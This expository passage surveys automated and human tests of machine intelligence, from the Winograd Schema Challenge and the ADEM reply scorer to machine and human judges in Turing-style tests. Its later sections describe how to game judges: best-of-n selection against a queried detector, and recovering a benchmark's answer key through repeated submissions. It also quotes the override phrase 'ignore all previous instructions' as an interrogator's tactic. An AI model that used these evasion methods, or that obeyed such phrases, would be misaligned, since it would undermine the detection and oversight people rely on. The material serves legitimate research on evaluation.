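The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought the Turing test's weakness was its use of conversation, which lets a machine get by on simple tricks. A chatbot can store hundreds of evasions, such as a remark about an uncle who asks the same thing every Christmas, and never work out an answer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Levesque objected to competitions in which judges had declared clearly unintelligent programs, such as the chatbot Eugene Goostman, "winners" of the Turing test. He wanted a test that would be trivial to mark and hard to game.

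His answer, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, was a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People see this at once, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" refers to. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets only one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50% on average.

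The changed word must not give the answer away by itself. Levesque ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out a sentence about whether a racing car or a school bus was going "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Good pairs were difficult to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. A hundred would have been plenty to distinguish people, who get about 95% right, from the programs of 2011, which did little better than guessing. But a few hundred sentences cannot cover much of what people mean by common sense.

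The challenge ran only once as a competition, in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others contained hand-written knowledge for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the standard collection came in 2018, at 57.1%. In May 2019, a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on 273 of the sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%. The most successful programs all used language models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

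The 90.1% result came from the team that also produced WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid workers online. Programs were approaching human scores on the original challenge without having common sense, so the team tried to make a harder test by filtering out problems where statistical patterns gave away the answer. Kocijan and colleagues respond that many of the new problems are flawed and don't meet Levesque's conditions. The collection is also large enough to be good training material, and it helped the team's own model score so well on the original challenge. Models later came close to human performance on all benchmarks of this kind.

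The models had learned to work out pronouns in sentences like these. Simple word associations cannot explain their scores. One study found that associations could solve only 37 of the 273 sentences, for example because people more often speak of repairing a roof than repairing a tree. A program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%, far below 90%. Memorising the public examples cannot explain the scores either, because in June 2019 one model scored 89.0% on a version of the challenge whose test questions came from an unpublished collection.

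Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, nevertheless conclude that the challenge failed to test common sense. They cite a study by Yanai Elazar and others, which attributed the apparent progress to lenient marking, clues left in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't give the right reason, or even pick it from a list. The evidence is strongest for models trained specifically on such sentences. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's study didn't cover newer models without this training, and their own assessment of language models' common sense dates from 2022.

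The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. In 2013, other researchers suggested asking for explanations of the answers as a safeguard. The designers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark them. They now suspect that this decision hastened the challenge's defeat, but also that if they had required explanations, they would now be writing about how hard those are to mark. The original collection no longer works as a challenge, although researchers have adapted the format for other uses, such as checking whether a model assumes that a surgeon is a man.

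### ADEM, the network that rated replies

An answer key is of little use for chat, where a question can have many good replies. Suppose someone suggests going to see a film. "Nah, let's do something active" is as reasonable as "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!", but the two have no words in common. The usual automatic scores counted how many words a reply shared with a reference reply, so if one of these were the reference, the other would score badly. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) tried to replace these scores with ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), a neural network trained on human ratings.

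The team collected 4,104 replies to conversations on Twitter, some by people and some by three different programs. Paid workers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. ADEM turned the conversation so far, the reference reply and the new reply into lists of numbers (vectors) **c**, **r** and **r̂**, and predicted the rating as

score = (**c**ᵀ*M***r̂** + **r**ᵀ*N***r̂** − α)/β,

where *M* and *N* are tables of values that the network learned, and α and β keep the scores roughly between 1 and 5. In effect, ADEM gave a high score to a reply that resembled the conversation and the reference reply in the ways that had mattered to the raters.

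ADEM's scores for 616 replies it hadn't trained on had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2, one of the word-counting scores. This was a large improvement, but ADEM's scores still accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the ratings. Unlike the judge in Turing's test, ADEM scored single replies without taking part in the conversation, and it judged whether they were appropriate, not whether a person had written them. It also needed a reference reply, which isn't available for a new conversation.

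In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) used ADEM, an automatic scorer, to rate Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher. ADEM gave them an average of 2.75. The average was the same when the researchers reversed the word order, and 2.73 when they jumbled the words. Replies that simply repeated the conversation scored 3.03. A chatbot that always answered "fantastic! how are you?" would have scored higher than the real reply in 87% of conversations.

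The formula helps explain this. For a given conversation and reference reply, **c** and **r** are fixed, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in **r̂**. The score therefore keeps rising as **r̂** moves in one direction, rather than peaking at an ideal reply. If two good replies both score 4, any reply whose vector lies halfway between theirs also scores 4, even if it is nonsense. Sai and colleagues recommend a scoring formula without this limitation.

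They also searched 470,000 Twitter messages for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation, which is best-of-*n* selection with a very large *n*. The average ADEM score rose from 2.75 to 3.93, and a faster search that only looked at promising messages reached 3.62. But selection made the conversation worse, and people gave 250 of the replies ADEM scored highest an average rating of 1.9 out of 5. In one conversation, someone mentioned getting over a cold, and ADEM scored an offer of an autographed copy of something above "colds are no good, hope it clears away soon".

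One of ADEM's creators largely agreed in an essay for ML Retrospectives. The paid workers had tended to write short replies, and ADEM seemed to have learned to give short replies higher scores. A student who tried it on 84 hand-written replies found that it gave the short ones an average of 3.5, whether or not they were relevant. The essay also reports that in an early experiment on another set of Twitter replies, ADEM's scores had no correlation with human ratings, a result the team left out of the paper. The essay's author knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a chatbot, but still thought a similar network could work with far more data and several human ratings for each reply.

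### Where the four attempts differ

| Test | What the computer took over | What a high score is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Intelligent Signal Test | Marking | Agreement with people on simple facts | Whether the machine can explain or use them |
| CAPTCHA | Setting the puzzles, marking and the verdict | Ability to solve that type of puzzle | Whether the visitor is human |
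| Winograd Schema Challenge | Marking | Ability to work out pronouns in short sentences | Whether the machine has common sense elsewhere |
| ADEM | Rating the replies | Resemblance to replies that raters liked | Whether the reply makes sense |

The CAPTCHA and the Winograd Schema Challenge took programs the longest to beat, and beating them required real advances in reading text. Both had clear right answers, so the easiest way to score well was to learn at least a narrow version of the skill being tested. ADEM's scores were predictions of how people would rate a chatbot's replies, and Sai and colleagues could raise them without improving any chatbot. McKinstry's test had clear answers, but its questions were so simple that stored answers or word statistics might be enough to pass.

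A website can also discard a CAPTCHA once programs solve it, because the puzzle only has to keep bots out for now. A test of intelligence or common sense, however, has to support a conclusion about the machine that remains true after the test is over. The Winograd scores were accurate in 2019, but inferring common sense from correct answers about pronouns was no safer than it had been in 2011.

None of the four tests allowed follow-up questions after a good answer. An interrogator who heard that the trophy was too large could ask whether it would fit if someone took it off its stand, or whether a bigger suitcase would help. Kocijan and colleagues suggest either free-form questions and answers about longer texts, or interactive questioning to find out how deeply a machine understands. They accept that computers have difficulty marking free-form answers accurately, so using them would give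 up much of the convenience that made the Winograd Schema Challenge attractive.

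## Can a machine do the judging?

In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine acts as the judge and tries to tell people from machines. He wanted to test "naive psychology", the everyday ability to recognise mental states in oneself and others. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for Watt, a machine passed if it judged as well as people do, because this would suggest it had a similar understanding of how people and machines behave. A machine that judged better than people might have a different kind of intelligence.

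Hernández-Orallo wanted machine judges for another reason: they can keep learning as the imitators improve. In his 2020 paper, he argued that machines should eventually replace people both as judges and as the standard to imitate.

Watt's and Hernández-Orallo's aims can conflict. If a chatbot fools most people, a machine that correctly labels it a chatbot is a good detector but doesn't judge as most people do. Recent studies have mostly measured detection, and machines have done very well at it in some conditions and very badly in others.

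### Sorting finished transcripts

Hager and colleagues gave machine judges 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party tests that Jones and Bergen ran. For each pair, they asked the judges which of the two witnesses was human. All the judges were displaced, meaning they read the transcripts but could not question the witnesses themselves.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text | 89.4% |
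| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| The human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% |

GPTZero relies on language models' tendency to choose words that a language model would consider likely, whereas people's word choices are harder to predict. For each pair, Hager and colleagues picked the conversation that GPTZero rated more likely to be human. GPTZero was only 77.4% accurate when it classified each witness separately, so having a real person for comparison helps a machine judge too. Using word probabilities doesn't guarantee success, however. DetectGPT, an open-source detector that also uses them, scored 46.3% with a small, old language model.

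Newer and larger language models were generally better judges, with exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.2% without extended reasoning and 58.4% with the maximum amount.

The averages don't show how much accuracy depended on the machine witnesses' instructions. About half of these witnesses were given the persona of an introverted, nerdy student who is into internet culture. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human 95.8% of the time when the machine had no persona, but only 59.0% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6%. The human interrogators fell from 68.5% to 39.9%, so they usually mistook the machine with a persona for the human. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the persona altered what the machine talked about and how casually it wrote, but not how predictable its words were.

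The results for the rule-based chatbot ELIZA were reversed. Both leading language models caught it every time, while GPTZero caught it only 59.0% of the time. Anyone who reads ELIZA's replies for meaning can tell they are mechanical, but they lack the statistical pattern of a modern language model's text. Hager and colleagues therefore call GPTZero more of a language-model detector than an AI detector.

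The gap between machines and people in the table is not a fair measure of their abilities. The people had five minutes to think of questions, type them and reach a verdict, while the machines read the finished conversations. The machines also benefited from the people's work, because many interrogators had asked questions designed to expose a machine. The best machine judges were also newer than the programs they judged (ELIZA, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and a version of Meta's LLaMA), and Hager and colleagues suspect that the judges' training may have included text by these models.

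The team also checked whether a judge could learn this collection of conversations. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on nine tenths of the data, labeled with the right answers, and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on all the data. It scored 78.5%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. A classifier that used only the frequencies of the witnesses' words scored 47.0%, so word counts alone don't explain DistilBERT's score. But DistilBERT also read the interrogators' messages, so it may have learned how people react to a suspicious answer. The same machines also appeared in both the training and test conversations.

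This result makes a score of 78% hard to interpret, since a judge might reach it either by understanding conversation or by learning the habits of four chatbots. Hager and colleagues accept that the benchmark may be less effective for models trained on its data. They analysed the judges' errors in detail but withheld the list of exploitable cues, because publishing it could encourage developers to tune their systems to this one benchmark.

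### Is the evidence missing, or does the judge miss it?

People did little better than chance on those conversations. The machines' messages may have been so similar to human ones that there was almost nothing to find, or people may have overlooked evidence that was there. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first possibility a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. A normal Turing-style test cannot distinguish them, because the judge is wrong equally often either way.

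To separate them, Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, which consists of short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character is thinking or doing. They paired 119 answers by GPT-4 and 120 by GPT-5 with answers by people. All the answers were correct, so a judge couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes. The judges were 3,824 people, who each judged one pair, and the two language models, which each judged the pairs that included its own answers. Judges were asked to pick the human's answer half the time and the machine's the other half.

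The team measured performance with *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates a judge's ability from any habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. If *H* is how often the judge says "first" when the right choice is first, and *F* is how often the judge says "first" when it is second, then

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With *H* = 84% and *F* = 16%, *d'* is 1 − (−1) = 2. A judge who guesses or always says "first" gets 0, and a negative value means that the judge tends to choose the wrong answer. Each pair had only four judgments in each order, and the team used a standard correction for perfect scores, so the highest value possible in this experiment was about 2.6.

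| Judge | Machine answers by | *d'* when picking the machine | *d'* when picking the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4's score was negative because, as a judge, it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to pick the machine or the human. Its own answers were usually longer than people's, so this was right when it had to pick the machine and wrong when it had to pick the human. Length was the most informative difference between the answers, but GPT-4 did not consistently treat the longer answer as the machine's.

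To find out how much evidence of their source the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers on twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation, redundancy and emotional content. The classifiers distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. These figures are lower limits on the accuracy possible, since an optimal classifier could also use features left out of the twelve. People therefore did poorly with GPT-5 mainly because they failed to use the available evidence, which was only a little weaker than it had been with GPT-4.

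Many people relied on length to identify the machine, but GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not noticeably longer than human ones. They did have denser punctuation and fewer typos. When the task was to pick the machine, frequent chatbot users relied on the right features and did better. As a judge, GPT-5 used nearly all the informative features in the right direction.

GPT-5 explained its verdicts less accurately than people did. Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's stated reasons with the features that predicted its choices. GPT-5 generally named the right features but often got their direction wrong. For example, its explanations described detail as a sign of a machine, but it was more likely to judge detailed answers human. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between reasons and choices, it scored about 0.3, significantly lower than people. Testing a machine judge with altered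 answers is therefore a more reliable way to find out whether it uses a shortcut than asking it to explain its verdicts.

The 92.5% figure doesn't transfer directly to a Turing-style test in which the machine is trying hard to pass as human. Nobody had told GPT-5 to write like a person, and a developer could easily ask for more typos and less punctuation. GPT-5 also judged only answers from its own generation of models, so it's unclear whether it would recognise those of a different company's model.

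### Simple classifiers and recorded answers

In a much larger comparison, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. It covered more kinds of task, including captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation, naming the objects in a picture and predicting where people look. In most tests the judge saw a single recorded answer or conversation and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

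Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, an old and simple type of classifier. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and wording, and the classifier finds the boundary that best separates the human answers from the machine ones. The preprint version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), reports that people correctly identified 67% of human captions but only 46% of machine captions, an average accuracy of about 57%. The classifier correctly identified 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, an average of about 78%, without seeing the pictures.

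In the conversation task, the classifier averaged 66% and people 57%, even though the classifier received one sentence at a time and people read the whole exchange. They evidently relied on different cues. BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, was the hardest system for people to identify and the easiest for the classifier, so its ranking as an imitator depended on which judge a developer used.

The classifiers had an advantage because they had trained on labelled answers, while most of the human judges had received no feedback. Zhang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving some people a short training session and retraining the classifiers on equally few examples. People then did better on captions, the two were about equal on conversation, and the classifiers kept their lead on word association. In the vision tasks, people pulled ahead in estimating colours, but the classifiers stayed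 ahead in object detection and eye movements. The classifiers' original lead therefore depended partly on the amount of practice. In real use, however, a classifier can train on far more than a few dozen examples, while people cannot easily study thousands.

A more serious weakness was that accuracy fell in all three language tasks when a classifier was tested on a machine absent from its training data. The classifiers still beat people on captions and word association but did slightly worse than people on conversation. Real-world detectors regularly encounter unfamiliar machines because developers keep releasing new models.

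### When the judge has to ask the questions

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on a mobile app, which the journal version still reports. A human judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then said which was which. People had done only modestly better than chance on recorded conversations, but in the live test they were right every time, even when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines.

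The live judges could choose topics such as family and age, or ask about advanced chemistry that few people would know. But they also succeeded partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused a question by stating that it was an AI program, and because its reply times and lengths differed from those of people typing on phones. When the team ran 188 more trials with a LLaMA-3 model and its safeguards switched off, the judges were no longer always right. They did better in longer conversations, of up to eight exchanges, so being able to keep asking questions still seems to have helped.

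Machines may be better than people at reading transcripts. *When machines judge humanness* describes an experiment by researchers at the Université Paris Cité that tested how well machines judge when they can also ask questions. Seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each questioned 20 human volunteers and all seven models. They could ask up to ten questions and then had to say whether the witness was human. Each interrogator questioned each machine twice, once when it had a brief instruction to act human and once when it had a detailed persona. In total, there were 140 tests with people and 98 with machines.

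The interrogators caught a machine in 3 of the 98 tests. All three machines had only the brief instruction, and the Russian business magazine Инк reports that their answers were too neat and structured. No interrogator caught a machine with the persona, a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes occasional typos. On average, the models gave machine witnesses an 88% probability of being human, compared with 78% for real people.

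Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that the interrogators correctly identified the person in 123 of the 140 human tests. A judge who called everybody human would have been right in all 140. The interrogators were right about 88% of the people and 3% of the machines. With the two groups weighted equally, their accuracy was about 45%, so their distinguishing advantage was slightly below zero.

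The choice of questions may be part of the explanation. The models' questions were most often about emotions, memories and behaviour, and their verdicts were most often based on how authentic the witness's personality and feelings seemed. A language model can invent a touching memory as easily as a person can recall one. Simple measurements such as answer length were no longer much help either, since machines with the persona averaged 39 words per answer and people 38. ChatGPT's questions focused on feelings and relationships, Claude's on reasoning and those from Mistral's model on hobbies, but no approach worked.

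These failures don't prove that machines can't do live questioning. The interrogators were general-purpose models from around the first half of 2025, with no training for the job. They faced one witness at a time, whereas Hager and colleagues' judges always had a person to compare with the machine. But even with that comparison and with questions written by people, models of a similar age were also poor judges in Hager and colleagues' benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 60%. The Paris researchers suggest longer conversations, better instructions written with cognitive scientists, and committees of human and AI judges. Their experiment does show that giving a chatbot the role of interrogator isn't enough to automate the job.

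### Does detecting style say anything about intelligence?

The best machine judges in these studies succeeded largely by recognising style. Zhao and colleagues had removed every wrong answer before the judging began, so the remaining answers came from people and machines that had all understood the stories, and judges could tell them apart by typos and punctuation. A judge who caught GPT-5 by its punctuation had found no fault in its understanding, and could catch a machine far more intelligent than any person in the same way.

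When a machine judge mistakes a program for a human, that isn't evidence that the program is intelligent. GPTZero often mistook ELIZA for the human, even though ELIZA only follows a few rules. Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between how well systems imitated people and how they scored on conventional measures of performance. For example, GIT scored higher than BLIP on the standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP imitated people more convincingly.

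Accepting any difference between a machine and a person as grounds for failure is reasonable for a website that wants to keep out bots but poor for a test of intelligence, because a machine can fail for reasons unrelated to how well it thinks. One could still argue that a Turing-style test never required the judge to look for intelligence, only for a difference of any kind. On this view, GPTZero is a perfectly good judge, and a machine that cannot hide its word statistics from it has not yet imitated a person.

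Style also creates a problem for Watt's test of the judge. He expected that a machine would need some understanding of minds to distinguish people from machines. GPTZero does it mainly with word statistics, and Hager and colleagues accept that this raises doubts about whether the inverted test measures an understanding of minds at all. An experimenter could improve the test by having the same person lightly rewrite every answer, so that length, punctuation and typos no longer differ and the judge has to decide from the content. GPTZero would then probably lose most of its lead, while judges who read for sense would lose much less.

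### What happens once developers can query the judge

None of the personas in these studies required access to the judge, yet a paragraph of instructions was enough to make Claude Opus 4.6 lose 37 percentage points. A developer who can send messages to the judge and see its verdicts can do much more.

Suppose a judge correctly rejects nine machine messages out of ten. The developer has the machine write 20 versions of each reply and sends one that the judge accepts. If the judge's errors are independent, at least one version gets through 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The judge is still as accurate on ordinary machine messages, but the developer now selects the messages it accepts. If the developer also trains the machine on those messages, the machine will eventually write such replies on the first attempt.

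This kind of optimisation has drawbacks. *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a study that compared replies by nine open language models with real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers tuned the models to imitate particular users, classifiers could still tell the replies from real messages 70–80% of the time. Tuning corrected sentence length and word counts more easily than emotional tone. Changes that made the replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real users had written, even when the researchers selected among several generated replies.

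That trade-off gives some help to a judge who reads for content, because a machine that escapes the style detector may start to miss the point of the conversation. How much this matters depends on what the machine is used for. A model that stands in for a survey respondent has to give the answer that person would have given, so a change of meaning makes its answer useless. A fraudulent account only has to write something plausible, and there are usually many plausible replies besides the one a particular person sent.

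Hager and colleagues withhold their list of cues, which helps a little by making tuning slower, but a learning procedure that can query the judge can still find the cues from its verdicts. Their benchmark has a similar weakness on the judges' side. Anyone can download the 557 pairs and submit answers for scoring. Changing one answer moves the score up or down by 0.18 percentage points, which shows whether the change was right. With enough submissions, a team could recover the entire answer key without reading any of the conversations, unless the website limits submissions. Developers could also use the transcripts to train models that are harder to detect. Hager and colleagues recognise this and would respond by releasing a new version with more complex dialogues.

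The alternative is to keep retraining the judge on the latest imitators, as Hernández-Orallo proposed. GPT-5's success at judging answers from its own generation of models is encouraging, because it shows that a model can become a better writer and a better judge at the same time. But Zhang and colleagues' classifiers did worse on systems they hadn't trained on, so a retrained judge may always be somewhat out of date when a new model appears. Zsófia Hajnal, part of a group at Corvinus University in Budapest that also tested chatbots as judges, told Qubit that AI needs to be better at recognising whether it is talking to a person or a machine than at pretending to be a person. To check whether it is, developers have to test each new judge against imitators that have had the chance to practise on it.

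## How well do ordinary people judge?

Turing specified in the 1952 broadcast that the jury should not know much about machines, and most Turing-style tests since then have used members of the public as judges. In the earliest case, people believed that a program had understanding when it had none.

### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s to converse like a psychotherapist. The program looks for trigger words and either gives a stock reply or turns the user's sentence into a question. If someone types "I am tired of my job", such a program can answer "Why are you tired of your job?" without any information about jobs or tiredness. People nevertheless credited ELIZA with understanding, and researchers now call this tendency to see human qualities in a simple program the ELIZA effect. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, traces it to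 people's sensitivity to subtle patterns, which is useful but also leads them to find meaning in nonsense, as readers of horoscopes do.

People accept nonsense even more easily when there is an excuse for it. Kenneth Colby's program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient. In 1972, psychiatrists who read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. Real paranoid patients also ignore questions and change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, a "model" of autism that never answered and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

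### The Loebner Prize

In November 1991, ten judges took part in what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test, at Boston's Computer Museum. The organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Hugh Loebner had promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test, and the most humanlike program each year would win a smaller prize. Equipment trouble left only two human witnesses alongside six programs, and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

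The prize committee knew that no program could pass if judges were free to ask anything, so it added two rules. Each conversation had to keep to one topic, chosen by the witness's side, and judges could not use "trickery or guile". One suggested guideline was that judges ask only what they might ask a stranger sitting next to them on an aeroplane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" was acceptable, but "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" was a trick question.

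Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the machines and the people. On average, the two people ranked as the most human. But the judges put a program on the human side of the line eight times out of sixty, and five of those verdicts went to Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber, who was a referee at the event, points out that whimsy is a style, not a topic. When the program's replies made no sense, they still seemed to fit its stated topic.

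The judges also made the opposite mistake. Shieber counted three who thought Cynthia Clay, a human witness who talked about Shakespeare, was a computer, though the organiser, Robert Epstein, counted only two such errors. At least one judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade as trickery. He also suggested asking the same question several times, but that was forbidden too. Because the organisers had banned adversarial judging, the five judges who called the program human could not try the tests its author thought would expose it.

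Shieber's wider complaint was that an annual prize rewards tricks. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first year, and for the next twenty-five years everyone builds bigger springs, because nobody can invent the wing in time for the next contest. He proposed instead rewarding research that experts judged promising.

The contest later dropped the limits on topics, but entrants still gave their programs excuses for poor answers. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1998 winner, which posed as a 14-year-old stranded on a desert island and using the web to call for rescue. The contest adopted the three-party format in 2004 and last ran in 2019. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) records that nobody had won the main prize in the contest's first 25 years.

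### Eugene Goostman

In 2014, the University of Reading held a competition at the Royal Society in London to mark sixty years since Turing's death. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The organisers treated Turing's forecast for the year 2000 as a 30% pass mark and announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test.

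*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) repeats the philosopher Jack Copeland's objection that the forecast was never a pass mark. It also repeats his objection that the persona may have made the judges more tolerant, since a boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for bad grammar and for not knowing things.

Fooling a third of the judges is also a modest result. In a recent experiment by Jones and Bergen, online workers chose ELIZA over a real person 27% of the time, even though ELIZA had no backstory. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different judges and rules, but it suggests that a program can approach 30% mostly through its judges' mistakes.

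### Ten million guesses

Judging became harder with language models. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that attracted over 1.5 million players in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with one partner and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and each side typically sent four or five. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and had names, jobs and personalities. The designers gave them local news and weather, made them pause as if typing, and told some to make spelling mistakes or to leave if the other person offended them.

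Players were right 68% of the time overall. They recognised people in 73% of games and bots in 60%. Jannai and colleagues call the figure for bots not much higher than chance, but that comparison understates how well the players did, because they leaned towards answering "human". They called 73% of people human and 40% of bots. With people and bots weighted equally, their accuracy was 66.5%, a distinguishing advantage of about 0.17, so the bots did not pass. The players might have done better if so many hadn't pretended to be bots. Some opened with "As an AI language model", and those who fooled the most partners often reused replies that real bots had sent them in earlier games.

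With so many games, the team could compare different lines of questioning.

| What the player did or talked about | Share of bots caught |
|---|---|
| Commented on spelling | 54.7% |
| Discussed social media trends | 55.4% |
| Discussed opinions, religion or relationships | about 60% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% |
| Asked for something that AI usually refuses | 64.9% |
| Discussed geopolitical conflicts | 68% |

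Players who looked at spelling did worse than average, probably because they noticed a bot's deliberate mistake and took it for a human one. Those who made requests a chatbot would refuse did better. Other players switched languages and found that a bot whose character spoke only English would reply sensibly while denying it knew the language. The table doesn't prove that any question works, since better judges may have chosen better questions.

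### A machine that people preferred to people

Jones and Bergen ran three-party experiments that came much closer to Turing's game than two-minute chats with one partner. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each of the 284 participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and up to five minutes to question both. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages. Other researchers later used the transcripts to test machine judges.

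In a further study, Jones and Bergen had another 205 Prolific workers play 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
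| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Interrogators had a distinguishing advantage of −0.23 against GPT-4.5 with a persona, so they had noticed a difference between the machine and the person but misread it. One might object that the machine isn't really indistinguishable from people if someone who knew to choose the witness that seemed less human could easily tell them apart. Jones and Bergen answer that one of two human witnesses might also regularly seem more human than the other. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old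 who uses slang.

More time helped the judges a little at most. Among Prolific workers facing LLaMa-3.1 with its persona, accuracy was 35% in the five-minute games and 44% in the 15-minute games, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. Judges might still notice more in conversations of an hour or longer.

### What the interrogators asked

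Turing imagined questions about sonnets, chess and sums. In the five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they simply asked if the witness was human. (One game could include several of these.)

The interrogators who did best typed something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a chatbot's instructions, like "ignore all previous instructions". Weintraub had proposed much the same test in 1991. Few interrogators sent such messages, and Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether the messages exposed the machine or skilled interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Language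 models have learned from huge numbers of descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce another.

Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style of writing, such as a typo or an informal phrase. Their verdicts were more accurate when they were based on how the witness handled questions or on a gap in the witness's knowledge. One interrogator judged a witness to be human for not knowing "something that any AI should know". In 1991, some judges had taken Cynthia Clay for a program because she knew so much about Shakespeare, although none of the programs there knew anything about him. By the time of these experiments, a lack of knowledge had become a reasonable sign that a witness was human, at least until developers told machines to feign it.

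The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, and they were more accurate with nearly every type of question. They could also ask about local slang or where to eat on campus. Yet they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, over their fellow students, more than two-thirds of the time. Neither frequent use of chatbots nor knowledge of how language models work consistently predicted accuracy.

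### Humanlikeness and intelligence

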